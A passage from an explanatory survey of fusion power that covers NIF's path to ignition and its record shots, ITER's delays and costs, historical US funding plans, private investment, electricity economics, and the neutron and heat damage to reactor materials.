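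These faults were hard to separate, because a loss of light changed the symmetry and a lopsided shell was more easily punctured. *Ignition at NIF*, a later review talk, focused on how they interacted. The instruments used in 2012 measured total neutron output well but gave less information about the shape and composition of the fuel. High-resolution three-dimensional simulations later accounted for most of the shortfall, but by then the physicists knew the experimental results and which defects to include.

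### Nine years of repairs

The team first tried to solve the problem by compressing the fuel less. In 2013 it made the start of the laser pulse stronger, which heated the fuel more and so reduced its compression. The stronger start also removed material from the capsule's surface faster and smoothed out the ripples. By 2014 the fuel was releasing about as much energy as it had received. But the *Roadmap* explains that a less compressed capsule needs more laser energy to ignite and has a lower potential gain.

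Researchers then switched from plastic shells to diamond ones. Diamond is much denser, so the shell could be about a third as thick, which allowed a shorter laser pulse. The cylinder's wall had less time to expand, so the cylinder needed much less gas, and this reduced the scattering. They also used thinner filling tubes. By 2018 the best yield was about 55 kilojoules, still less than a thirtieth of the laser energy.

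That figure made ignition look further away than it was. *Progress towards achieving ignition on the National Ignition Facility*, a tutorial from this period, estimated that the hot spot's pressure multiplied by its confinement time had to rise by only 30 per cent. Near ignition, a small improvement makes the fuel hotter, the extra fusion heats it further, and the yield climbs steeply. The Lawson criteria were therefore a better measure of the remaining distance than the yield.

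The team then made the capsules larger, so that they absorbed more energy. The larger capsules left less room in the cylinder for the beams, which made the X-rays uneven. Physicists corrected this by slightly changing the wavelengths of some beams, so that waves in the plasma moved light from one set of beams to another, an effect that had been a nuisance in 2012. In February 2021 a capsule released 0.17 MJ, and for the first time helium nuclei gave the fuel more heat than compression did.

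Six months later the yield rose eightfold. Between the two shots the team made the cylinder's entrance holes smaller, which kept more X-rays inside, and lengthened the laser pulse slightly. The longer pulse shortened the coast time, the interval between the end of the pulse and peak compression. The shell spreads out as it coasts, which weakens the compression. The capsule was also of excellent quality. *Influence of mass ablation on ignition and burn propagation* (2022) compared the two shots in a simplified simulation that treats the capsule as perfectly round, and found that the yield should have risen about thirteenfold.

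### Two definitions of ignition

*Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) reported the August 2021 result as ignition. The capsule released 1.37 MJ from 1.92 MJ of laser light, a gain of 0.72. The claim was correct by Lawson's definition because fusion heated the fuel faster than the fuel lost energy.

Wurzel and Hsu give a precise test for this. By the moment of peak fusion, the helium nuclei must have deposited in the hot spot at least 1.4 times the energy it then contains. Only about half of their energy has arrived by then, and a little escapes, so the total they carry must be about three times the hot spot's energy. Wurzel and Hsu describe the August shot as the start of a spreading burn.

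In 1997 a committee of the US National Research Council had chosen a different standard for NIF, a fusion yield greater than the laser energy. This means a scientific gain above 1, which the August shot did not reach. Lawson's definition describes what happens in the fuel, regardless of how efficiently the laser drives it. The committee's definition is easier to check and closer to what a power plant requires, although it still ignores the electricity the laser uses.

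Livermore tried several times in late 2021 to repeat the August shot, which had achieved ignition, but its best attempt released about half as much energy. The newer capsules had more flaws, and so close to the ignition threshold, a small flaw made a large difference to the energy released.

### December 2022

The next design was meant to tolerate flaws. Engineers raised the laser energy by about 7 per cent, to 2.05 MJ, and the designers used it to drive a slightly thicker diamond shell. A thicker shell better protects the fuel from defects on the shell's surface and holds the fuel together a little longer. Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the success to a shorter coast time and more energy in the hot spot. They also show that mixing and lopsidedness both raise the kinetic energy that the implosion needs to ignite.

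The first test, in September 2022, released only about 1.2 MJ because the implosion was lopsided. The team rebalanced the beams, and on 5 December the capsule released 3.15 MJ, a gain of 1.5, which met the committee's definition of ignition.

Kritcher (2024) reports that Livermore's simulations had predicted a gain above 1 for this design. A machine-learned forecast had also favoured success. She estimates that about 4 per cent of the fuel burned, compared with 2 per cent in August 2021. These figures agree with the yields, since the capsule held about 0.22 milligrams of fuel, which would release about 74 MJ if all of it fused.

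| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1.93 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.92 | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| September 2022 | 2.05 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

The triple product does not track progress after August 2021. Wurzel and Hsu note that it falls in the best shots because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner.

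By October 2025 the laboratory had exceeded a gain of 1 on ten occasions, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), a summary of a review by the Livermore team, attributes the rise in yields to better capsules, modelling and instruments, and to an increase in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.2 MJ.

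### A smoother layer of tungsten

The April 2025 record came from changing the capsule, with hardly any extra laser energy. NIF's diamond shells contain a little tungsten, which absorbs the most energetic X-rays before they can heat the fuel. Manufacturers used to put it in a thin layer of uniform concentration. In *Mix mitigation by continuous capsule doping in high-performance implosions*, Clark, Hohenberger and colleagues used high-resolution simulations to trace much of the remaining mixing to the sharp edges of this layer. Tungsten-bearing diamond and pure diamond absorb X-rays differently, so the density jumps at each edge during the implosion, which makes the boundary unstable.

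The remedy was to let the concentration rise smoothly from zero to a maximum and then fall back to zero in the same way. Clark and colleagues calculated that this could double the yield. Hohenberger, Clark and colleagues found in *Demonstration of mix mitigation and record performance using continuous dopant targets* that the yield did double compared with a similar shot with the old layer, and that the best new capsule released 8.6 MJ. The Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* gives an increase in neutrons of up to 2.2 times and a hot-spot temperature of 20.1 keV. If the capsule held as much fuel as the one in December 2022, nearly 12 per cent of the fuel burned.

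The simulations did far better here than in 2012, when they were wrong by a factor of 400. But the task was easier, because the designers were predicting the effect of one change to an implosion that already worked, using codes corrected by more than a decade of experiments. The results still vary. Brunton (2026), in slides from Livermore, lists two shots with the new capsules at the same laser energy that released 8.6 and 5.0 MJ. Brunton describes the new design as apparently more forgiving, but two shots are too few to establish that.

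For about 20 years, Livermore's measurements of diamond's melting temperature under extreme pressure disagreed with quantum mechanical calculations by roughly 20 per cent. New experiments showed that the calculations were close and the old measurements were off by more than 1,000 degrees, as The Brighter Side of News' *Diamond's extreme melting point could unlock more fusion energy* reports. Designers choose a first shock strong enough to melt the diamond shell, because partly melted diamond compresses unevenly. The corrected figures may let them use a weaker shock, which would leave the fuel cooler and easier to compress.

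### Wall-plug gain

NIF's capacitors take in 300 to 400 MJ of electricity for each shot, according to Hurricane. For the April 2025 record, the wall-plug gain was therefore at most

8.6 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.02 to 8.6 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.03

The true value is lower, because equipment other than the capacitors also uses electricity. In December 2022 the figure was about 0.01. The record shot released 2.4 kilowatt-hours of heat, from which a turbine could make about 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, worth about 5 cents.

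NIF turns only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of its electricity into light on the target. A plant with such a laser and a 40 per cent efficient turbine would need a scientific gain of roughly 360 to 480 just to power itself, compared with 24 if the laser were 10 per cent efficient. Much of this inefficiency comes from old technology, because NIF excites its laser glass with flashlamps, which waste most of their light. Light-emitting diodes and laser diodes can excite the glass far more efficiently, though nobody has built a diode-driven laser of NIF's energy.

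### What a power plant would need

OKDIARIO, drawing on Livermore's pages, reports that a future plant would fire 5 to 20 shots per second. If a plant fired a 2 MJ laser that was 10 per cent efficient, and each target had a gain of 100, each shot would use 20 MJ of electricity and produce 202 MJ of heat. A turbine would turn that heat into about 81 MJ of electricity, leaving 61 MJ, or 17 kilowatt-hours, to sell. At 10 shots per second, the plant's net output would be about 610 megawatts.

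| | NIF | Illustrative plant |
|---|---|---|
| Shots at full energy | at most a few per day | 864,000 per day |
| Laser efficiency | 0.5 to 0.7 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Scientific gain | 4.13 at best | 100 |
| Fusion energy per shot | 8.6 MJ at best | 200 MJ |
| Affordable price per target | not a consideration | well under 84 cents |

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, each shot would earn 84 cents. That has to pay for the laser, the building, the staff and the target, so a target could cost perhaps 20 cents. NIF's targets cost thousands of dollars or more, and specialists spend weeks growing, polishing, inspecting and assembling them. Mass production would make them much cheaper, but the plant would use more than 300 million a year, and the shots of late 2021 showed how much a few flaws in a capsule can matter.

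Burning more of the present fuel cannot by itself raise the gain to 100. If every nucleus in NIF's 0.22 milligrams fused, the gain would be about 36. A yield of 200 MJ with a third of the fuel burned would require 1.8 milligrams, about eight times as much. A much larger share of the laser energy would have to reach the fuel to compress that much with the same laser energy.

Direct drive, in which the beams strike the capsule itself, could deliver several times more energy to the fuel, but any unevenness in the beams then acts directly on the shell. The best published gain for direct drive is 0.02, which Wurzel and Hsu list for OMEGA, a laser at the University of Rochester. OMEGA has little more than a hundredth of NIF's energy, so the result doesn't show what direct drive could do at full size. It would be hard to test this at NIF, because its beams come in from the top and bottom to suit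 the cylinder.

A plant would also have to shoot each target into a hot chamber, track it in flight, hit it to within a small fraction of a millimetre, and clear out the debris within a tenth of a second. Its windows and mirrors would have to survive the neutrons and X-rays from each explosion, and it would have to make its own tritium. NIF does none of this, and technicians there place each target by hand or with a slow positioner. The laser glass needs hours to cool.

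Livermore's planned upgrades to NIF would close only part of the gap in gain. Engineers intend to raise the laser energy to 2.6 MJ, and AIP quotes John Lindl, the review's lead author, as hoping for yields above 30 MJ. A 30 MJ yield would mean a gain of about 12, half of what a plant with a 10 per cent efficient laser needs to power itself. Brunton's timeline puts a successor with yields above 200 MJ in the 2040s.

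### A weapons laboratory's machine

The United States built NIF mainly to maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) says the laser's task is to reproduce the conditions of a nuclear detonation safely in a laboratory. The data improve computer models of weapons and help show whether ageing parts still work. Brunton's slides justify higher yields mainly by the stockpile research they would allow.

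Some ignition shots now serve weapons research directly. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2025 in which a team led from Los Alamos cut windows into the cylinder so that X-rays from the burning fuel could escape. The capsule still released 2.4 MJ, even though any leak of energy can prevent ignition. The team wants to use the X-rays to test how materials behave under extreme heat and radiation, which is a central question in weapons research.

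The delay from 2012 to 2022 is a fair measure of how hard ignition was, because ignition was an explicit goal and a large, well-equipped laboratory worked on it for more than a decade. NIF's low efficiency and slow firing rate are much weaker evidence that a fast, efficient laser is hard to build, because a weapons laboratory needs only a few good shots and has little reason to save electricity. Nobody has yet spent comparable money on such a laser or on a cheap target. Weapons funding also kept NIF open after 2012, when an energy programme that had missed its goal by a factor of 400 might well have lost its budget.

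## ITER: how money and project size set the pace

NIF reached ignition on a weapons budget. Tokamak research had no such funding, and the next machine after JET was so expensive that no government wanted to pay for it alone. Planning for that machine, ITER, began in 1985, and its current schedule puts the first D-T plasma in 2039.

### Twenty-one years to an agreement

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and called for wider international cooperation on fusion. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began designing a joint reactor in 1988. By 1998 their engineers had a detailed plan for a tokamak with a ring radius of about 8 metres, which would ignite and release 1,500 megawatts. It would have cost about $6 billion in 1989 prices.

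The governments objected to the price. The United States left the project, and the remaining partners asked for a machine at half the cost. The engineers dropped the goal of ignition, settled for a gain of 10 and reduced the ring radius to 6.2 metres. They finished this smaller design in 2001, and it is essentially the machine now under construction.

In 2003 the United States returned, and China and South Korea joined. India followed in 2005. The partners spent much of this time arguing over whether to build in France or Japan. They chose Cadarache, in southern France, in 2005 and signed the agreement in November 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) dates the start of construction to 2010. The design was nine years old by then, and the partners had not been waiting for a discovery in physics.

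### What ITER has to do

The goals have not changed since. The ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) lists 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of plasma heating, in 400-second pulses, and later a gain of 5 in continuous operation. The confinement formula fitted to data from earlier tokamaks determined the machine's size.

ITER will not generate electricity. A 40 per cent efficient turbine would turn its 550 megawatts of heat into 220 megawatts of electricity, but the site will draw roughly 300 megawatts during a pulse. ITER can therefore demonstrate a large scientific gain even though it could not power itself.

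The coils that make the field around the ring have a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes and store 41 gigajoules, nearly 40 times as much energy as the previous record holder, a magnet at the CERN particle laboratory. These and some of ITER's other coils use niobium-tin, a brittle superconductor that withstands strong fields. Engineers knew how to make the material from the start, but no industry existed to make it in the quantity ITER needed. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, explains that factories around the world had been making about 15 tonnes of niobium-tin strand a year, and ITER needed almost 700, which would have taken 47 years at that rate. Nine suppliers raised output to as much as 100 tonnes a year and finished the strand in about eight years. The magnets as a whole still took some 17 years, until 2025.

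### How the dates and the cost moved

| Schedule adopted or proposed in | First plasma | D-T operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019, later 2020 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The planned start of D-T operation thus moved back twelve years over a fourteen-year period. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* measured the latest delay by the date of first plasma, while the ITER Organization prefers to cite the four-year delay to D-T operation. The four-year figure is fairer because the first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief test with hydrogen at less than a hundredth of the full current, after which crews would have gone back to installing major parts. Under the 2024 schedule, the machine starts with most of those parts in place and reaches full magnetic energy in 2036, three years later than under the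 old schedule.

Estimates of ITER's cost growth differ. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports a rise from about $5 billion to more than $22 billion. The Congressional Research Service, which adjusts for inflation, starts at $10 billion and adds $5.2 billion for each of the delays announced in 2016 and 2024, so by its count the real cost has doubled.

Both totals may be too low. Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six members share the rest equally, but the members contribute mostly components rather than money. According to the ITER Organization's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*, most governments do not have to publish what those components cost them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States had contributed more than $2.9 billion by 2023, and equates this with about 9 per cent of the international cost. Taken literally,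 those figures imply a total of about $32 billion.

### Why construction fell behind

Each government wanted its own industry to learn to make fusion components, so the members divided up even identical parts. South Korea made four of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors and Europe made five. Europe made ten of the main ring coils and Japan made nine, one of them a spare. This spread the knowledge widely, but firms with different habits had to make very large pieces that fit together to within millimetres, and the central organisation did not control their budgets.

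Engineers assemble the tokamak from nine modules, each a 40-degree slice of the ring that contains a vessel sector, two coils and a thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the cold magnets. The sector edges to be welded together did not match the specified shape. Inspectors also found leaks in the cooling pipes of a thermal shield, where chloride residues and mechanical stress had cracked the steel. In July 2023 crews had to lift an installed module back out of the pit, and Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that disassembly took about half a year.

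Workers then built up the faulty edges with fresh metal, machined them to shape, and replaced the pipes. The repairs took three years and ended in 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Metallurgists have known for generations that chlorides crack stressed stainless steel. This was a failure of quality control that a better theory of plasma would not have prevented.

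Licensing caused further trouble. The French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding, and some of the rules were poorly suited to a tokamak. In June 2026 the ITER Council welcomed the regulator's decision to exempt the vessel from French law on pressure equipment and expected the exemption to save time and money (ITER Organization, *38th ITER Council Meeting*, 2026). The pandemic also closed factories, and Barabaschi admitted that parts of the earlier planning had been too optimistic.

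One costly change did come from research. In 2024 the project replaced beryllium with tungsten as the material facing the plasma. Beryllium is toxic and erodes quickly, and Barabaschi said no planned fusion reactor would use it. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the switch at about $1 billion. ITER will begin with a temporary tungsten wall that contains no cooling water, because a disruption or a beam of runaway electrons could puncture a water-cooled wall and flood the vessel.

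### The state of the machine in late 2026

The last vessel sector reached the site in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). On 25 and 26 November, crews lowered the seventh of the nine modules into place. It weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear and passed between two installed modules with as little as 48 millimetres to spare on a side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the other two. Welders can then join the sectors into a single sealed chamber.

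Assembly is about six months ahead of schedule, but that schedule dates only from 2024 and already allows for the earlier delays. Barabaschi reports that the project completed all its planned work in 2024 and 2025 and came in under budget. These are the project's own figures, but the installed modules support them. The improvement followed a reorganisation and new contracts, which suggests that management had caused much of the delay.

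Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told the journalist Adam Becker that fusion experiments have always needed 10 to 15 years to approach their peak performance. JET took fourteen years from its first plasma to its record gain, and at that pace ITER would reach its peak in the late 2040s. Becker (2025) points out in *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI* that fusion companies' timetables leave no room for such a period.

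Size also slows learning. In the 1970s a laboratory could build a tokamak in a few years, find its faults and correct them in the next one. ITER's first plasma is now scheduled for 51 years after JET's, a gap longer than most careers. Because ITER is the only machine of its kind, its builders also have to avoid mistakes that earlier physicists could fix in the next machine, so they add tests, reviews and spare capacity, which take more time.

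### The American plan of 1976

Many fusion researchers say that fusion is late because nobody ever paid for it. They mainly cite the *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran American energy research. The plan estimated that a first demonstration reactor would cost roughly $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars. The date depended on how fast the money came, and the planners described five possible paces, which they called Logics.

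| Pace | Demonstration reactor | Average budget per year, if the total is $15 billion (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I | perhaps never | no set amount |
| Logic II | 2005 | $560 million |
| Logic III (reference case) | 1998 | $750 million |
| Logic IV | 1993 | $1,000 million |

Logic V, the fastest, aimed at 1990. Logic I meant steady research without a deadline, and the planners warned that it might never lead to a practical reactor. A chart that has circulated online for years shows this as a line that holds the budget at its 1978 level, labelled "fusion never".

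Actual spending fell below even that line. The federal budget for magnetic fusion was about $330 million in 1978. It peaked at about $470 million in 1984, but that was worth only some $300 million in 1978 dollars. By 1997 it was about $230 million, or $90 million in 1978 dollars. The Congressional Research Service's figures imply a fusion budget of about $800 million in 2024, or some $170 million in 1978 dollars. Nearly a third of it went to ITER.

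The plan's $15 billion is about $75 billion in 2026 money, twice the cost of the Manhattan Project (about $37 billion) and less than a third of the cost of Apollo (about $260 billion). By 1990 the United States had spent the equivalent of about $28 billion on fusion over nearly four decades, less than it spent on the Manhattan Project in four years.

Unsteady funding also wasted some of that money. Livermore spent $372 million on a giant magnetic mirror, a straight machine with strong fields at both ends to reflect escaping plasma. The government shut it down in 1986, as soon as it was finished, before anyone had run an experiment in it.

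### What more money could have bought

The spending record fits the planners' warning but doesn't confirm the rest of the plan. The lack of a reactor after decades of low budgets is to be expected whether money was the only obstacle or one of several.

The physics was much less settled in 1976 than a plan with target dates implied. The French tokamak TFR had reached a triple product about 350 times too low for a gain of 1. Nobody had found that strong heating shortens the confinement time, or that a plasma can switch into the high-confinement mode. To have a demonstration reactor running in 1998, engineers would have had to fix its size in the late 1980s, before TFTR and JET had burned deuterium and tritium. TFTR missed its intended gain by a factor of nearly four. A power reactor designed on the same assumptions could have fallen short in the same way and cost many times as much.

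A larger budget would have produced some of these answers sooner, because laboratories could have built several machines at once. It would have done little to speed up realistic simulations of turbulence, which needed the computers that a far larger industry produced in the 1990s. Lack of money better explains the delay in materials research. The 1976 plan included intense neutron sources for testing reactor walls, but half a century later Becker reported that there was still no facility for the years of testing that a reactor's materials need.

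The low budgets partly reflected a judgement about fusion's value. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1980 that called for a demonstration plant by the end of the century. Then energy prices fell, and by 1985 the government saw less urgency and had dropped the date. Utilities could buy coal, gas and fission plants that already worked. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing each had a single customer, a government that cared more about speed than price, whereas a fusion plant has to compete with every other way of making electricity. Europe and Japan ran programmes of similar size to the American one, but neither built a fusion power plant, even though Japan had hardly any oil or gas of its own.

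Underfunding largely explains why no tokamak has beaten the results of the 1990s, since a machine like ITER could have started a decade or two earlier if governments had paid promptly. But it does not make the 1998 date credible. Tammy Ma, a leading NIF scientist, similarly told Becker that a worldwide effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could speed up fusion power, but she rejects the common claim that the science is finished and only engineering remains.

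### Private money

Investors have lately begun to supply money that governments did not. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, counted about $1.9 billion of investment in private fusion companies by 2021 and $9.8 billion by 2025. The European Fusion Association's *European fusion industry unites behind stronger voice* (2026) cites a total of €13 billion by June 2026, with more than 85 per cent from the United States and China and about 5 per cent from the European Union. Some of the Chinese money comes from state-owned firms, so not all of this investment is strictly private.

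That is more than half of ITER's official cost and about a fifth of the 1976 plan's. But at least 45 companies with very different designs share it, and a few of them, such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems, hold much of the total. The money may therefore pay for several experiments on the scale needed for a gain of 1, which is valuable after decades with hardly any, but it will not pay for a series of power plants.

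In a survey that the Congressional Research Service quotes, 70 per cent of fusion companies expected fusion to supply electricity to a grid by the end of 2035, and 89 per cent by the end of the 2030s. They were divided on whether a plant would be commercially viable by then. Companies that need to raise money have reason to give early dates, and some of those dates have already passed. Helion, backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, said in 2021 that it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024. It did not, but it still has an agreement to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028.

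### What the electricity might cost

A fusion plant's fuel would cost very little, so the price of its electricity would depend mainly on the cost of building the plant and the number of hours it runs. For each kilowatt of capacity,

cost per megawatt-hour = (*f* × *K* + *m*) / (8.76 × *A*)

*K* is the construction cost per kilowatt, *f* is the fraction of that cost that lenders and owners must recover each year, *m* is the yearly upkeep cost, and *A* is the share of the year that the plant runs. One kilowatt of capacity running all year produces 8.76 megawatt-hours.

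Suppose that the first commercial plant costs $10,000 per kilowatt, roughly the price of an expensive fission plant. With *f* at 8 per cent, upkeep at $200 a year and the plant running 80 per cent of the time, the electricity costs

(0.08 × 10,000 + 200) / (8.76 × 0.8) ≈ $143 per megawatt-hour

or about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. If repairs keep the plant shut for half the year, the cost rises to $228. To sell at $80, which a buyer might pay for clean power that does not depend on the weather, the builders would have to bring construction down to about $4,500 per kilowatt. ITER offers little guidance. Its €22 billion would come to more than €100,000 per kilowatt if it had a turbine, but it is a laboratory and the first of its kind. Barabaschi himself says that commercial fusion will need new ideas to make machines simpler and cheaper.

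Costs usually fall as manufacturers gain experience, and economists express this as the percentage saved each time the total number built doubles. If fusion plants became 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling, roughly the record of solar panels, the cost would fall from $10,000 to $4,500 by about the twelfth plant. At 10 per cent, this would take about 190 plants, and at 5 per cent, nearly 50,000. Solar panels are small, identical and made in factories by the million, whereas large fission plants are assembled on site under strict licensing and became more expensive in the United States and France as more were built. A plant that resembled ITER would have more in common with the fission plants, which is one reason many private companies want smaller machines that a factory could produce in series.

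## The power plant that has not been built: walls, neutrons and tritium fuel

Even if ITER works and engineers learn to keep a D-T plasma burning for months, they would still not know how to build a power station around it. In *DONES performance, experimental capabilities and perspectives*, Ibarra, Królas and colleagues (2025) list three factors that determine whether fusion can serve as an energy source: whether the plant makes enough tritium, how many hours a year it runs, and how much of its output is left to sell as electricity. All three depend partly on the materials around the plasma.

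### What a fusion neutron does to steel

A 14 MeV neutron travels about 5 centimetres through steel before it hits a nucleus. A head-on collision gives an iron nucleus up to 7 per cent of the neutron's energy, or about 1 MeV. Knocking an iron atom out of its place in the crystal takes only about 40 electronvolts, so the struck atom can displace thousands of others within a trillionth of a second. Most of these soon settle into vacant places. The rest leave gaps in the crystal or lodge between the rows of atoms. The neutron continues and may collide more than 50 times before it slows to the speed of the atoms around it, according to *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026).

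Physicists measure this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times neutrons have knocked each atom out of place. They calculate it from the energy of the collisions, so it includes atoms that fall back into place. One megawatt of fusion neutrons through each square metre for a year causes about 10 dpa in iron, according to Fischer's *Neutronic Requirements for Fusion Reactor Material Irradiations* (2005).

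A fusion plant that releases 2.5 gigawatts and converts 40 per cent of it to electricity would produce 1 gigawatt. Its neutrons would carry 2 of the 2.5 gigawatts. If the wall has an area of 1,300 square metres, each square metre would receive about 1.5 megawatts, and the steel would accumulate about 15 dpa in a full-power year (a year of uninterrupted operation at full power). *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials for a near-term DEMO* (2014), a European assessment, used the same figure for DEMO, the planned European demonstration plant.

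| Location of the steel | Approximate damage (dpa) |
|---|---|
| Pressure vessel of a water-cooled fission reactor | 0.1 over its life |
| Inside the core of such a reactor | up to a few per year |
| Core of a fast fission reactor | 20 to 50 per year |
| ITER's wall | 1 over its life |
| DEMO's first wall | 12 to 18 per full-power year |
| Inner vessel of ARC, a compact tokamak design | 44 per full-power year |

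The dose by itself is familiar from fast fission reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down and damage steel more quickly than DEMO would. The design study *ARC* (2014) quotes an estimated lifetime of 150 to 200 dpa for ferritic steel, the type that most fusion designers prefer.

Fusion neutrons produce much more gas inside steel than fission neutrons do. A neutron with more than a few MeV can enter an iron nucleus and drive out a helium or hydrogen nucleus, but most fission neutrons have too little energy to do this. In DEMO's first wall, each displacement per atom (dpa) comes with about 12 helium atoms per million atoms of steel, whereas in a fast fission reactor the number is usually below 1. Much of the hydrogen escapes from hot steel, but the helium stays and collects in tiny bubbles.

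The damage makes steel harder but more brittle, because clusters of displaced atoms obstruct the faults that slide through the crystals when metal bends. This effect is worst below about 350 °C. At higher temperatures, the gaps left by displaced atoms move and merge into holes, which helium keeps open, and the metal swells. Designers choose ferritic steels mainly because they swell far less than ordinary stainless steel. But ferritic steels lose their strength above about 550 °C, which leaves a fairly narrow range of working temperatures. The upper limit also restricts the coolant's temperature and therefore the turbine's efficiency.

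The amount of helium the wall can tolerate is uncertain. *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials* (2013) calculates that iron at the first wall would gain up to 140 helium atoms per million a year, and says that about 400 per million changes how irradiated steel fractures. The European assessment cautiously assumed 220 a year. At these rates the wall would reach 400 per million in two to three full-power years. However, *ARC* cites evidence that one type of steel survives 500 per million with somewhat less ductility. The 2013 study also doubts that dpa is a suitable measure of damage, because its value depends heavily on the nuclear data used and hides differences between radiation environments.

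The problem is concentrated near the plasma. In the layers behind the first wall, helium production in iron falls below 10 atoms per million a year. Designers therefore plan to replace the inner parts regularly and keep the outer ones. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* relates the life of the wall to the energy that it can let through:

fusion energy per square metre = dose limit / (0.8 × dpa per megawatt-year of neutrons)

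With a limit of 50 dpa and Fischer's conversion, each square metre of wall lasts for 50 / (0.8 × 10) = 6.25 megawatt-years of fusion energy. That yields about 22,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth about $1.75 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. With a limit of 20 dpa, the value falls to $700,000. Either sum might pay for a square metre of new wall, but it also has to cover the rest of the plant and the revenue lost during the months of replacement.

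### Heat on the exhaust plates

Helium nuclei give the plasma 500 megawatts in the illustrative plant, and the same amount of heat has to leave it again. Over the whole wall this would be only about 0.4 megawatts per square metre. But heat that crosses the plasma's edge follows the magnetic field lines into the divertor, where it lands on narrow rings. If there are two such rings, each 50 metres around and 5 centimetres wide, the load is

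500 megawatts ÷ 5 square metres = 100 megawatts per square metre

The surface of the Sun gives off 63. The best water-cooled plates can withstand about 10 continuously and 20 for short periods.

Operators would therefore have to remove about 90 per cent of the heat before it reached the plates. They can do this by adding neon or argon at the plasma's edge. The gas radiates the heat as light in all directions, which spreads it over the wall. If operators add too much, the gas leaks into the centre, where it cools the plasma and dilutes the fuel. Existing tokamaks use this method routinely, but none has had to radiate so much power for so long.

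The material of the plates also matters. Heat flows through a plate only if its surface is hotter than its cooled side, and the difference is the heat load times the thickness, divided by the conductivity. For 8 millimetres of tungsten at 10 megawatts per square metre, this gives

10,000,000 × 0.008 / 110 ≈ 730 degrees

Steel conducts heat about a quarter as well as tungsten, so the same thickness of steel would need a temperature difference of about 2,700 degrees to carry the same heat, and it would melt. Tungsten does not melt until 3,422 °C.

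A thinner plate would run cooler but would wear through sooner. Nuclei from the plasma knock atoms out of the surface. A plate that lost a tenth of a nanometre per second, less than one layer of atoms, would lose about 3 millimetres in a year of operation. Experiments with pulses of a few seconds hardly reveal such wear. Tungsten resists this wear well because its atoms are heavy. A deuterium nucleus needs roughly 200 electronvolts to dislodge one, and the plasma near the plates can be much cooler than that. Carbon also tolerates great heat, but it erodes more easily and absorbs tritium.

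Tungsten has its own drawbacks. It is brittle, and a few tungsten atoms per hundred thousand in the centre of the plasma radiate enough to spoil the plasma's performance. Neutrons slowly turn some of the tungsten into rhenium and osmium, which make it more brittle and a poorer conductor. It also needs a copper alloy behind it to carry heat to the water, and copper tolerates high temperatures and neutrons less well than tungsten does. Ibarra and colleagues still consider tungsten alloys the only feasible candidates for the plasma-facing surface.

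### Why no laboratory can run the test

Engineers would like to expose steel to fusion neutrons until the end of its intended life, then pull, bend and break it. No existing machine can provide that exposure. Fission reactors supply plenty of neutrons, but these produce too little helium in the steel. Spallation sources, which fire protons at a heavy metal, make some neutrons with far too much energy, which produce too much gas in the steel. Small accelerators can make D-T fusion neutrons, but fewer than 10¹⁴ per second, and Ibarra and colleagues say that materials tests require about 10¹⁷.

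ITER cannot reproduce the neutron damage expected in a power plant either. Ibarra and Hasegawa (2025), in *Overview of IFMIF/EVEDA project and DONES Programme*, estimate about 1 displacement per atom (dpa) over ITER's whole life, compared with 20 dpa in a single full-power year of a power plant. Królas, Praena and colleagues (2024) write that DEMO's materials should withstand 20 to 50 dpa before replacement.

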